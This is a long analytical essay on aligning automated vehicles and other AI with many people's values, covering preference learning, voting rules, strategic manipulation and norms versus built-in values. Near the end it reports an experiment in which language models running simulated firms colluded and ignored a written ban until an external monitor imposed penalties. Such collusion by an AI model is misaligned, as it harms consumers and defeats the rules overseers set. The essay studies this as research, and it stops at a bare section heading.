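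One response is to record how people drive around automated vehicles. Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to people following automated vehicles. *Modeling driver behavior in car following interactions* used road tests to model how individual drivers follow an automated vehicle and a human-driven one. Such data fit today's mixed traffic better, but they will also become outdated as fleets grow and their software changes. For example, Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars add at least 2 metres to their safety margin. If the cars do this by following at a greater distance, more people may cut in front of them, and engineers would then need new recordings.

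### Asking again as values change

Software can also collect feedback while it learns. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), software tried out behaviour based on its current estimate of people's values, and simulated people compared the results. The comparisons therefore covered situations that the software's own behaviour produced, which earlier recordings might not contain.

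In a new version of the firefighter simulation, this let the learned values reproduce 96.8% of preferences, up from 91.5%. In a simulation of a car that balances reaching its destination against pedestrians' safety and a smooth ride, the share rose from 77.1% to 90.8%. An earlier algorithm that also asks questions reached 89.0% with the car, so most of that gain probably came simply from asking questions. But simulated people never get tired or give answers that contradict their driving, as a real driver might if she said she would always wait for the cyclist and then didn't when she was late for work.

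Her answers may also change over the years. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue that machines should treat values as changing over the long term, not as fixed preferences. They point out that different values can produce the same behaviour, as happened in Roadworld, and that people make short-term compromises without abandoning their values. Someone who speeds to a hospital one night hasn't stopped valuing safety. They present an argument rather than an experiment, but it is a good reason not to update a car's objective after every unusual week.

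The meaning of a value can change, as well as its importance. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes an app through which people ask others for everyday help. For a group of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should take much more help than they gave. A group supporting older people rejected that definition, because the older people mostly needed help and rarely offered it. This group defined fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Software that kept the first definition and updated only the weight given to each value would have wrongly rated fairness as unimportant to the second group. This is a serious problem for any method that assumes a value means the same thing to everyone, and more data on people's choices would not fix it.

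Changed behaviour doesn't always mean changed values. Pan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, inferred the preferences of taxi drivers in Shenzhen from their movements, using features such as distance to the airport. A new driver who starts going to the airport more often may have learned that she can find passengers there, while her preferences have stayed the same.

Continued updating carries a further risk when the machines themselves change human behaviour. Suppose drivers cut in closer because robotaxis always brake for them. A fleet that keeps learning from traffic could infer that people consider shorter gaps acceptable and start leaving shorter gaps too. The safety margin would then shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Engineers can reduce this risk by updating the car's predictions separately from its objective. They can use last week's recordings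 to update the fleet's predictions of how closely people cut in. They should change the gap it leaves a cyclist only after somebody has asked the people affected, including cyclists, who will probably give different answers from one another.

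## How can the values of many people be combined?

Cyclists, drivers and pedestrians may want different things from a junction, but its signal can show only one pattern of lights. The simplest solution is for an engineer to choose one objective for everyone, but this can go badly wrong.

Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, trained software to control a simulated traffic signal where two one-way roads cross. Its objective was to minimise the number of times cars stopped, as a stand-in for emissions, which are highest when cars pull away from a standstill. The software kept one road green and the other red permanently, so cars on the green road never stopped and those on the red road stopped once and never moved again. No other behaviour could score better, because the objective counted stops but ignored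 how long they lasted.

A limit on how long a light may stay red would prevent this, and Korecki and colleagues accept that designers could choose a better objective for such a simple junction. They are more concerned about systems in which nobody can foresee every way an objective might fail. In their example, all the drivers start out wanting few stops, but those stuck at the red light come to care more about how long they wait. A signal that responded to that change would let them go.

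### A vote every five seconds

Their alternative lets drivers choose between objectives while the signal is running:

1. Engineers train a separate model for each objective, here few stops and short waits. From how full the incoming roads are, each model estimates how well giving green to either road would serve its objective over time.
2. The software rescales each model's two estimates into positive scores that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula as the route-choice model.
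3. Every five seconds, it polls the drivers on the incoming lanes. Each votes for the objective that the signal should pursue for everyone.
4. It turns the votes into weights. Under majority voting, the winning objective gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. Under proportional voting, each gets its share of the votes.
5. It adds up the weighted scores for each action and takes the action with the higher total.

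The two voting rules can disagree. Suppose few stops is objective A, short waits is objective B, and the drivers vote 6 to 4 for A:

| | Action one | Action two | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective A's scores | 0.55 | 0.45 | One |
| Objective B's scores | 0.10 | 0.90 | Two |
| Majority voting | 0.55 | 0.45 | One |
| Proportional voting | 0.37 | 0.63 | Two |

Under proportional voting, the total for action one is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37. Action two wins because it is only slightly worse for A but far better for B. With these scores, A's supporters would need nine out of ten votes to get action one. Proportional voting therefore lets a minority prevail when the choice affects its objective much more than the majority's.

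However, the stakes come from the models' estimates, and drivers can't say how strongly they feel. The estimates also depend on the units. If engineers measured waits in tens of seconds instead of seconds, B's two estimates would be a tenth as far apart, and its scores would become about 0.45 and 0.55. Proportional voting would then favour action one by 0.51 to 0.49, although nothing on the road had changed. Rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't make them comparable.

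*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers a similar problem, where ethical theories vote on what a machine should do. It adjusts each theory's scores for how widely they vary, so that a theory doesn't gain influence just by using larger numbers. The same adjustment would remove the effect of units at the signal, but it assumes that each objective deserves the same typical influence, which is a value judgement.

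### What the simulation found

Korecki and colleagues tested the controllers at six traffic levels, from 17 to 64 cars, with 100 one-hour simulations at each level. Half the drivers preferred few stops and half preferred short waits. Average speeds differed little between controllers. The controller trained only to reduce stops nearly eliminated them but caused extremely long waits. The one trained only to reduce waits kept switching the lights, which nearly eliminated waiting but caused many stops. The results of both voting controllers fell between these two. Proportional voting did better than majority voting at four traffic levels and equally well at a fifth. At the busiest level, it produced fewer stops but longer waits.

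The researchers also trained two controllers on both objectives at once. One used an equally weighted sum of the two measures and again produced almost no stops but very long waits. The other multiplied the measures, and in light traffic it produced fewer stops and shorter waits than proportional voting. In heavy traffic, proportional voting roughly matched the better of the two controllers on each measure.

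So the results favour combining objectives, but they are weaker evidence for voting. The researchers didn't test a controller that gave the two models' scores fixed equal weights, which might have done just as well without any voting. The simulated drivers also never changed their minds, so the idea that stuck drivers would switch their votes remains untested. The simulation had only one junction, two objectives and no pedestrians, and every driver voted honestly.

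### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Adding a third objective creates a new difficulty. Suppose three groups of equal size rank few stops, short waits and low noise:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | Few stops | Short waits | Low noise |
| Delivery drivers | Short waits | Low noise | Few stops |
| Residents | Low noise | Few stops | Short waits |

Two of three groups prefer few stops to short waits, two prefer short waits to low noise, and two prefer low noise to few stops. Whichever goal the signal is set to serve, a majority would prefer a different one. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

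The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), his theorem concerns procedures that turn the rankings of a fixed, finite group of people into one group ranking. If there are more than two alternatives, no procedure meets all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
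- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two objectives or two actions, so it doesn't rule out Korecki and colleagues' controller. It would apply if people voted by ranking three signal plans. The city could still choose a plan, but its procedure would have to break at least one of the theorem's conditions for some combination of rankings, and the city could decide which condition matters least.

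Restricting the choice to a single number avoids the problem in many cases. Suppose drivers vote on the longest time a light may stay red. Each has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority decisions never form a cycle, and the median favourite wins. If three drivers want 40, 60 and 80 seconds, the limit is 60. This result depends on the restriction on how drivers rank the limits.

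Asking voters for more than a ranking can also help. If they grade each plan as good, acceptable or poor, a city can rank the plans by their median grades and satisfy versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. But the voters must mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". Similarly, the economist Amartya Sen showed that using numerical scores for how strongly each person feels avoids the impossibility only if one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. The signal's rescaled scores rely on such comparisons.

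Some philosophers apply the theorem to the values inside one decision-maker, treating each value as a voter. The strict priority order that a robotaxi might use behind a delivery van meets every condition except non-dictatorship, because its top rule overrides all the others whenever it ranks one option above another. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem doesn't apply to moral values, because a value's ranking of the same options is fixed, unlike a person's. A designer who knows how each rule ranks the options doesn't need a procedure that works for every possible ranking.

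### Will people vote honestly?

Even a good procedure can fail if people misstate what they want. Suppose nine drivers each vote for one objective. Four vote for few stops, three for short waits and two for low noise, so few stops wins. If the two who want low noise prefer short waits to few stops, they would do better to vote for short waits, which would then win 5 to 4.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows how general this problem is. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, allows every possible ranking, and has at least three possible winners. Any such rule is either dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win, or manipulable, meaning that a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't show that people will lie often, or that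 they will know enough about other people's votes to gain by lying.

Korecki and colleagues argue that their signal avoids the theorem because it offers only two options. This is true of a single vote between two objectives if drivers care only about which objective wins, but a driver at a red light probably also cares about getting a green one. Even if she wants few stops for the city as a whole, she may vote for short waits because that will let her go sooner. The researchers say that drivers vote without knowing exactly how the result will affect them, but a driver can see which road she is on. The polls also repeat twelve times a minute, which allows 4,096 sequences of signals in that minute, and her preferences among those sequences may not reduce to two options.

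Rules that allow only some kinds of preference can remove the incentive to lie. If a city set its red-light limit by averaging votes for 40, 60 and 80 seconds, the driver who wants 80 could ask for 140 and raise the limit from 60 to 80. Under a median rule, asking for 140 would leave the limit at 60, and asking for less than 60 would move it further from what she wants, so she has no reason to lie.

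The signal could instead draw one driver's ballot at random in each poll and follow it. Every driver would have an equal chance of deciding, and none could gain in that poll by misreporting which objective she preferred. Luck would largely even out over the 720 polls a signal holds each hour, though it would not in a one-off decision such as choosing a government.

### One machine with several people to serve

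A machine that learns from people's behaviour faces the same problem, even without a vote. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies one machine that acts for several people, called principals, who have different preferences. In the main case, each person demonstrates some behaviour, and the machine then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's benefits. An extension of Gibbard's theorem to rules that use chance applies here too. It implies that, if preferences are unrestricted, demonstrating honestly can be everyone's best strategy only under mechanisms that mix rules allowing just two outcomes with rules letting one person choose, both of which are unattractive.

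People can easily gain from exaggerating their preferences under a common learning method that matches the average of their demonstrations. Suppose two people show a car how much room to leave a cyclist. One wants 1 metre and the other wants 1.5 metres. If both demonstrate what they want, the car learns 1.25 metres. If the second person leaves 2 metres, the average becomes the 1.5 metres she wanted. Fickinger and colleagues show that software can quickly work out the best exaggeration even in more complex cases, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection against manipulation.

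Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person demonstrating it. For example, a driver who always leaves cyclists 2 metres on her own commute will spend more time stuck behind them. The researchers prove that honesty is the best strategy under any mechanism if people care enough about these consequences compared with what the machine does later. Even weaker concern helps. In an example with three voters and three options, it cut the share of possible preferences that gave a voter reason to vote strategically from a third to a ninth.

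This gives learning from recorded trips an advantage over polling drivers, since tapping a screen takes almost no effort. But the full guarantee is hard to meet, because a driver who expects the machine to control her local junction for years might well accept a few slow commutes to influence it.

Demonstrations also tend to leave out compromises. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with these benefits:

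| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If each person demonstrates a favourite, neither chooses option 2, although it has the highest total.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found similar problems when software learns from people's comparisons. In the worst case, one dishonest person can make the result of an existing method almost worthless to the group. Methods that make honesty everyone's best strategy can also serve the group badly. With k people, the total benefit from any such method can fall to 1/k of the best achievable, or a tenth for ten people. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that the method may have to follow one person whose wishes are opposed to everyone else's, or choose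 between two options that are nearly worthless to all.

They propose estimating each person's weights separately and taking the median of each weight. People then have little to gain from lying, and the possible gain shrinks as the amount of data grows. This guarantee assumes that the machine can adjust each feature of the outcome independently. That is doubtful at a junction, where a shorter wait on one road usually means a longer wait on the other.

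### Voting rules hidden in learning methods

Developers of language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit one scoring model to the results, often with the Bradley–Terry formula. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this amounts to a voting rule. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the formula ranks options by their Borda count, which measures how often people prefer an option to a randomly chosen alternative. The rule tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over options that divide them. It would do the same for road users comparing signal plans.

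A Borda count can change when somebody adds a near-copy of an option. Suppose 60 of 100 travellers prefer timetable P to timetable Q. An operator then adds Q2, which is the same as Q except for slightly longer waits, so everyone prefers Q to Q2. Counting one point for each traveller who prefers an option to each alternative gives:

| | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 120 |
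| Q | 40 | 140 |
| Q2 | – | 40 |

Q now wins, although 60 travellers still prefer P. Whoever draws up the list of plans can therefore influence the result without changing any votes. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with close neighbours, but someone has to define how similar two options must be to count as close.

A model that scores options by a weighted sum of fixed features may rank one option above another even when every person prefers the second. It has to fit all the comparisons with one set of weights, so it may get a unanimous comparison wrong to fit others better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a rule that avoids this by counting how many majority contests each option wins, and investigates the drawbacks of imposing requirements such as respecting unanimous preferences on weighted-sum models. *Enforcing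 Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also looks for ways to build voting guarantees into the training of these models.

Other methods don't reduce everyone's preferences to one score. A maximal lottery chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set so that, on average, no more than half of people would prefer any given alternative to its choice. In the cycle of few stops, short waits and low noise, each objective gets a probability of one third. A city could run three signal plans, each on a third of days. But if one plan beats every other by a majority, however narrow, the lottery always chooses it.

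*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes matching the probability of each group's top choice to the group's share of the population. If 60% of drivers want few stops and 40% want short waits, the signal would be set to minimise stops 60% of the time. By contrast, the proportional voting in Korecki and colleagues' controller blends the scores at every decision and may keep selecting the action that scores best on the minority's objective.

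None of these rules can recover information that nobody collected. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one divided evenly between two strongly opposed groups. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough. Asking each driver two well-chosen questions might therefore be much more useful than asking twice as many drivers a single question.

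Someone also has to decide which options people vote on. Some developers give their models a written list of principles, often called a constitution, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this leaves open whose principles to include and how to settle conflicts between them. Korecki and colleagues suggest that the public should help choose the objectives that drivers vote on.

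### Who gets a vote?

Theories of voting usually start with a fixed list of voters, but a mixed system doesn't provide one. Korecki and colleagues use "users", "drivers" and "vehicles" interchangeably, which works when every car has one driver. Suppose a vote is held in the airport example, where there are six driven cars, three empty robotaxis and one robotaxi with a passenger. Four drivers and the passenger want short waits, and two drivers want few stops. The robotaxi company sets all its cars to vote for few stops, perhaps to save energy.

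| Who votes | Few stops | Short waits |
|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle | 6 | 4 |
| Each person in a vehicle | 2 | 5 |
| Each driver, and the company once | 3 | 4 |

An empty robotaxi has no interests of its own, so giving it a vote gives its owner an extra vote. If a customer is waiting for the car, the city could instead give the vote to that customer, who might prefer short waits, but it would need the company's booking records.

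If each of a company's cars gets a vote, the company has more influence than its share of traffic suggests, because its cars all vote the same way. Suppose 11 vehicles vote by majority. Three belong to one company, and the drivers of the other eight are each equally likely to vote either way. The company wins whenever at least three of those eight drivers agree with it, which happens 86% of the time, although it has 27% of the votes. Each of the other drivers is on the winning side 58% of the time. Under proportional voting, the company's influence on the weights would stay at 27%.

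Repeated polling adds to the problem because a car that waits for a minute votes 12 times, while one that passes through in ten seconds votes about twice. This gives more say to people who have waited longer, which seems reasonable, but it would also give more votes to an empty car that keeps circling the block.

Rules that discourage lying don't help much when a company can gain votes by adding cars. If three cars vote for red-light limits of 40, 60 and 80 seconds, the median is 60, and it stays at 60 if the third car exaggerates and votes for 140. But if the company that wants 80 seconds sends two more cars, the votes become 40, 60, 80, 80 and 80, and the median rises to 80. Fickinger and colleagues make a similar distinction in discussing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users trained to make racist comments in 2016 by sending it messages that were both extreme and numerous. The researchers'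 remedy is aimed mainly at extreme messages, while the problem with a large fleet is its number of votes.

Allowing the company only one vote would stop it from multiplying its influence, but if it voted on its passengers' behalf, a thousand passengers would have no more say than one driver. Counting passengers separately avoids this. The company could still argue for its own interests when the city chooses the objectives, as other businesses do.

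*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) discusses anonymity, the requirement that a system treat all participants' preferences alike, as one of the most basic conditions for collective control of AI. Anonymity can't settle the fleet question of whether to count cars, people or companies, because it is compatible with all three. The paper also calls for a guarantee that people are never worse off for stating their preferences. Without this guarantee, a rider who tells a ride-hailing platform that she hates waiting might be charged a higher fare.

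Pedestrians are harder to include. They could vote by pressing a button at the crossing, but two pedestrians would have only 9% of the votes against 20 drivers. The poll would also leave out anyone who avoids the junction because it is too hard to cross, and a child may not understand what the vote is about. An appointed representative could speak for these people when the city chooses the objectives, but not in a poll held every five seconds.

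A city could instead set a maximum wait and a minimum crossing time for pedestrians, which no vote by drivers could override. Each limit is a single number, so the city could set it by taking the median of residents' votes. Each resident would vote once, whether they drive, walk or ride in a robotaxi, and a company's cars would have no vote.

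## Should values sit in the machines or in the rules for everyone?

A minimum crossing time at a signal protects pedestrians from every kind of driver, including those who don't care about pedestrians. A robotaxi company could instead program its cars to wait until everyone has crossed, but that would protect people only from those cars. Researchers have mostly studied the two approaches separately. As Osman (2025) notes in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, work on single agents tends to examine decision-making, while work on groups examines norms.

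The research on norms has a practical motive. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) points out that building values into an agent's reasoning requires full access to its inner workings. The operator of a shared platform often lacks that access, because other companies build the agents, but can still write the norms.

### Scoring a norm

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic model, in which the world is a set of states and actions move it from one state to another. A value is a preference over those states. Someone who values equality between men and women, for example, prefers a state in which both earn the same. The preference, written Prf(s, s′), is a number from −1 to 1. It is positive if the new state s′ is better than the old state s by that value, and negative if it is worse.

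Norms change where actions lead. Without taxes, a payday adds a worker's whole salary to her savings, while under a 20% tax it adds only 80%. A norm is aligned with a value to the degree that the changes of state it brings about are preferred:

alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

A path is a sequence of states the system can pass through while the norm is in force, and each move from one state to the next is a step. There are usually too many paths to check, so a computer samples some at random. The norm's score lies between −1 and 1. It depends on a particular person's preferences, so two people can score the same norm differently without either being wrong. The formula gives every path equal weight, though real drivers favour some over others.

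In their 2022 paper, Montes and Sierra score only the state at the end of each path. Averaging the scores of every state along the path can give a different result when players take turns. Suppose two players alternate, so that in each round one earns 9 points and the other earns 0. One measure of equality is 1 − 2|x − y| / (x + y), where x and y are the players' totals so far. It gives −1 after the first round and 1 after the second. Over ten rounds, the average is 0.64, but the final state scores 1. A traffic signal always makes one road wait while the other goes, so it will look less equal to a designer who scores every moment than to one who scores the hour as a whole.

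### Three norms for the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues tried their model on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player therefore earns 3 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

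They compared three norms: no tax, an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a flat tax of one-third. The players keep these amounts:

| | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| One defects | 9 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Both defect | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

The researchers scored each norm under four interpretations of equality. The strictest measures only the relative gap between the players' totals, and the loosest measures only a player's own gain. For each case, the researchers simulated 20,000 sequences of ten games.

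On the strict reading, the incremental tax did best when one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because it shrinks both totals by the same proportion. If one player wins 9 to 0 and both then cooperate, the totals are 15 and 6 without a tax and 10 and 4 with the flat tax. In both cases the poorer player has 40% as much as the richer one. Under the incremental tax the totals are 7 and 3, so the poorer player has about 43% as much.

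On the loosest reading, neither tax was ever better than no tax. On the two intermediate readings, the incremental tax was preferable only when the other player always defected. When both players chose at random, no norm was better than the others on any reading.

The random choices are a serious limitation, since the main purpose of most norms is to change what people do. Neither tax would give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Under the incremental tax, defecting still earns more than cooperating, by 4 to 3 against a cooperator and 3 to 0 against a defector. A fine of 4 for defecting would work, because defecting would then earn less than cooperating, by 5 to 6 against a cooperator and −1 to 0 against a defector. The model also discards the tax revenue, so the norm that best suits a strict egalitarian halves what two cooperators earn.

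### Value-alignment equilibrium

Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, let the players choose their strategies in the same game, without a tax. They define a value-alignment equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can better align the outcome with her own value by changing only her own strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium with alignment in place of payoff. The two equilibria are the same if the players meet only once and each values only her own payoff.

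One player might value equality, which the researchers measured with the gap formula above. Another might value personal gain, scored as −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1 for earning 0, 3, 6 or 9 in a round. In one version of the game, each player chooses a fixed probability of cooperating. In the other, player A can respond to the previous round, for example by copying player B's last move (tit-for-tat).

| A values | B values | Equilibrium with fixed rates | Equilibrium when A responds |
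|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Any rate, if both use the same one | Both cooperate |
| Gain | Gain | Both defect | Both defect |
| Gain | Equality | Both defect | Both defect |
| Equality | Gain | Both defect | Both cooperate |

With fixed rates, one selfish player is enough to prevent cooperation. If A cares only about her own gain, she always defects. B values equality, so he defects too rather than fall behind. If both cooperated, A would earn twice as much and the outcome would be just as equal, but neither player can bring this about alone.

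The last row is more encouraging because cooperating is in B's selfish interest when A values equality and plays tit-for-tat. If A tosses a coin for her first move, B averages 5.7 points a round over ten rounds by always cooperating, compared with 3.3 by always defecting.

Montes and Sierra list a second equilibrium for this case, in which A defects only after both players have defected. This seems to be a mistake, because against such a forgiving player B could cooperate in only 30% of rounds and average about 7.1 points. In the paper's own results, B's gain peaks at a low rate of cooperation.

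A value held by one participant can therefore improve a selfish participant's behaviour, but in this game it does so through the threat of retaliation. Two strangers who meet once at a junction have no second round in which to retaliate. The findings also come from simulations of a few simple strategies. Montes and Sierra have not established when such an equilibrium exists, and they leave for future work whether taxes or fines would move it.

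### Choosing a set of norms

A city needs many norms at once, and they may serve different values. In their 2022 paper, Montes and Sierra used a computer to search for the best set of norms for a simulated society of 200 people, ten of whom always tried to evade tax. The search could adjust the tax rates for five wealth groups, how the revenue was redistributed, the chance of catching an evader (up to 50%) and the fine. It scored equality by the spread of wealth after ten steps, and fairness by the share of evaders who ended up in the poorest fifth.

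| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| A combined score based on multiplying the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Under the norms that were best for equality, most of the evaders became the richest people in the society. Applying the max-min rule to values instead of people (last row) leaves the score on each value about a fifth below the best possible.

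The paper's proofs concern how to divide the credit among norms. Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, which is the average improvement a norm makes across all the orders in which a designer could add the norms. They prove that these credits add up to the whole improvement over a starting point without working norms. Fairness improved by 1.52, from −0.59 to 0.93. Catching evaders contributed 0.46, sharing out the money 0.45, the fine 0.42 and the tax rates 0.19. The fine's credit doesn't show that fines deter anyone, because the simulated evaders kept evading however large the fine was.

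Designers can also start from a ranking of values. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, give an example in which people walking to a destination find rubbish in their way. Civility ranks above timeliness, so the method gives civility a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. It scores how much each possible norm serves each value, multiplies by the weights and adds up:

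| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must clear rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| People must clear all rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| People may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The method excludes sets in which norms contradict or duplicate one another. Here that leaves at most one norm, and it selects the first. However, this result depends on the weights as well as the ranking. If the weight on civility were between 1 and 1.25, civility would still rank first, but every total would be negative and the best choice would be no norm. If the weight were above 5, civility would also rank first, but people would have to clear all the rubbish they saw.

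Adding up scores creates a further problem, which Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe in *Value-aligned AI*. Several "mediocre" norms that serve only minor values can together beat one that serves the most important value. With the same weights, a norm that adds 0.5 to civility scores 1, while four norms that each add 0.3 to timeliness score 1.2 together. If the civility norm is incompatible with the other four, the method would pick the four. The researchers prefer to rank the norms by the values they promote and then compare whole sets by their highest-ranked norms. This avoids adding up scores but, as with any strict priority order, a tiny gain on the top value can outweigh a large loss on the others.

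### Norms and values that adjust to each other

All these methods treat people's values as given. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that norms and values should adjust to each other. A system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values, so that people can follow both. In a value-alignment equilibrium, by contrast, the strategies have settled while the norms and values stayed fixed.

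Suppose a city lowers a speed limit from 30 to 20 mph. The robotaxis comply the same day, but most drivers don't. The city could change the limit or the penalty, or drivers could reconsider how much they value saving a minute compared with a child's safety. Ajmeri and colleagues call the first process norm revision and the second value reflection. They want systems to measure the mismatch continuously and start one of these processes when it persists.

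If the city removed its cameras, it could distinguish drivers who agree with the limit from drivers who fear a fine. Counting how many drivers comply would not be enough, because both groups obey the limit while the cameras are there. Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest that there may be two tipping points. At one, a shift in values forces a change in the norm. At the other, a norm permanently changes values, as when people who slowed down to avoid fines come to think that 20 mph is right. People stop trusting norms that change too slowly, and they can't coordinate when norms change too fast.

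The paper sets out six research challenges, including how to measure the mismatch and where the tipping points are, but contains no proof or simulation. It doesn't settle whether the norm or the values should change in a particular dispute. A company whose cars already comply would probably prefer the drivers to change. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that being near equilibrium can be good enough, and that disobedience is sometimes desirable because it can reveal a bad norm.

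### Comparing the two placements

The clearest advantage of norms is that they can apply to everyone. Suppose robotaxis make up 5% of the cars in a city and meet other cars at random. About 90% of encounters between two cars would involve no robotaxi, so robotaxi software couldn't affect them directly, and only one in 400 would involve two robotaxis. A norm can also influence people who don't share the value behind it. A road toll, for instance, gives a selfish driver a reason to avoid delaying others.

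Norms can also deal with harm that arises from how agents interact. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) is about harmful outcomes that no single agent chose, even when each agent is safe on its own. Törnberg argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) that aligning individual models will not be enough once AI agents interact in lasting populations. He adds that principles from human institutions may not work for machines, so researchers need to test them.

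*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test. Pairs of language models ran competing firms in a simulated market, where they could raise their profits by dividing up the products instead of competing. The researchers ran 90 trials under each of three conditions. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of trials. Adding a written ban to the models' instructions made no reliable difference. In the third condition, a separate program checked the public market results for signs of collusion and applied penalties set out in the rules beforehand. Severe collusion occurred in only five of those trials (5.6%).

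This is good evidence that a penalty can work where an instruction fails. It is weaker evidence against placing values in machines, because a sentence in a prompt is one of the least secure ways to do that. A robotaxi's braking, for example, doesn't depend on a written request that competes with a profit goal. The experiment also involved no people, and the market results were easy to monitor.

Rules are harder to enforce on a street. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 3 more than cooperating, so a fine deters a purely selfish player only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than 3. A fine of 4 is enough if she is caught every time, but it has to exceed 30 if she is caught one time in ten. A city that can't watch every crossing therefore needs heavy fines, which people may regard as unjust, or drivers who would stop anyway. If engineers program software correctly,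 it can comply every time, even at crossings the city doesn't watch.

Fines also work differently on machines. Törnberg notes that operators can copy, replace or reconfigure AI agents, which weakens both reputation and punishment. He concludes that identifiable people or organisations must be accountable for what the agents do. A fine may persuade a robotaxi company to change the software in its whole fleet, though it doesn't deter the car itself.

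Values inside machines are most useful where no rule applies or where the rule is wrong for the situation. A legislator can't list every object that might fall off a lorry. Even a familiar case, such as a van blocking the lane beside a solid line, needs an exception that the law may not include. A car that can compare the danger to a cyclist with the delay to its passengers has some basis for choosing. People must also be able to follow the norms, which is why pilots object to giving way to drones they can't see.

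Norms are easier to debate publicly than values built into machines, because residents can read a speed limit and campaign against it, while a company can keep its software private. But a norm that matches the public's values can still treat a minority badly. As an illustration, Serramia and colleagues applied their method to survey data from three European countries. The resulting recommendations would permit divorce and adoption by homosexual couples in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibit both in Albania. The method scores each norm by how strongly the population favours it, with no separate protection for the people a prohibition would affect. A designer who wants such protection has to add it as a limit that the scores can't override.

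The two placements overlap, because a norm can require machines to have certain values. Britain's draft safety principles, for example, require self-driving vehicles to behave like careful and competent drivers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that developers should align AI systems in general with standards suited to their social roles, instead of with the preferences of their users or makers. A robotaxi would then follow the public's standards for taxi drivers, even if its passenger wanted to go faster.

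The city can set a minimum time at the crossing that is long enough for most people, but a pedestrian on crutches may still be in the road when the light changes. A robotaxi that gives enough weight to her safety will wait, even if nobody wrote a rule about crutches, and so will most human drivers. For the few who wouldn't, the city still needs a law against driving at someone who hasn't finished crossing, and a realistic chance of catching those who break it.

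## Can unselfish machines make the whole system worse?

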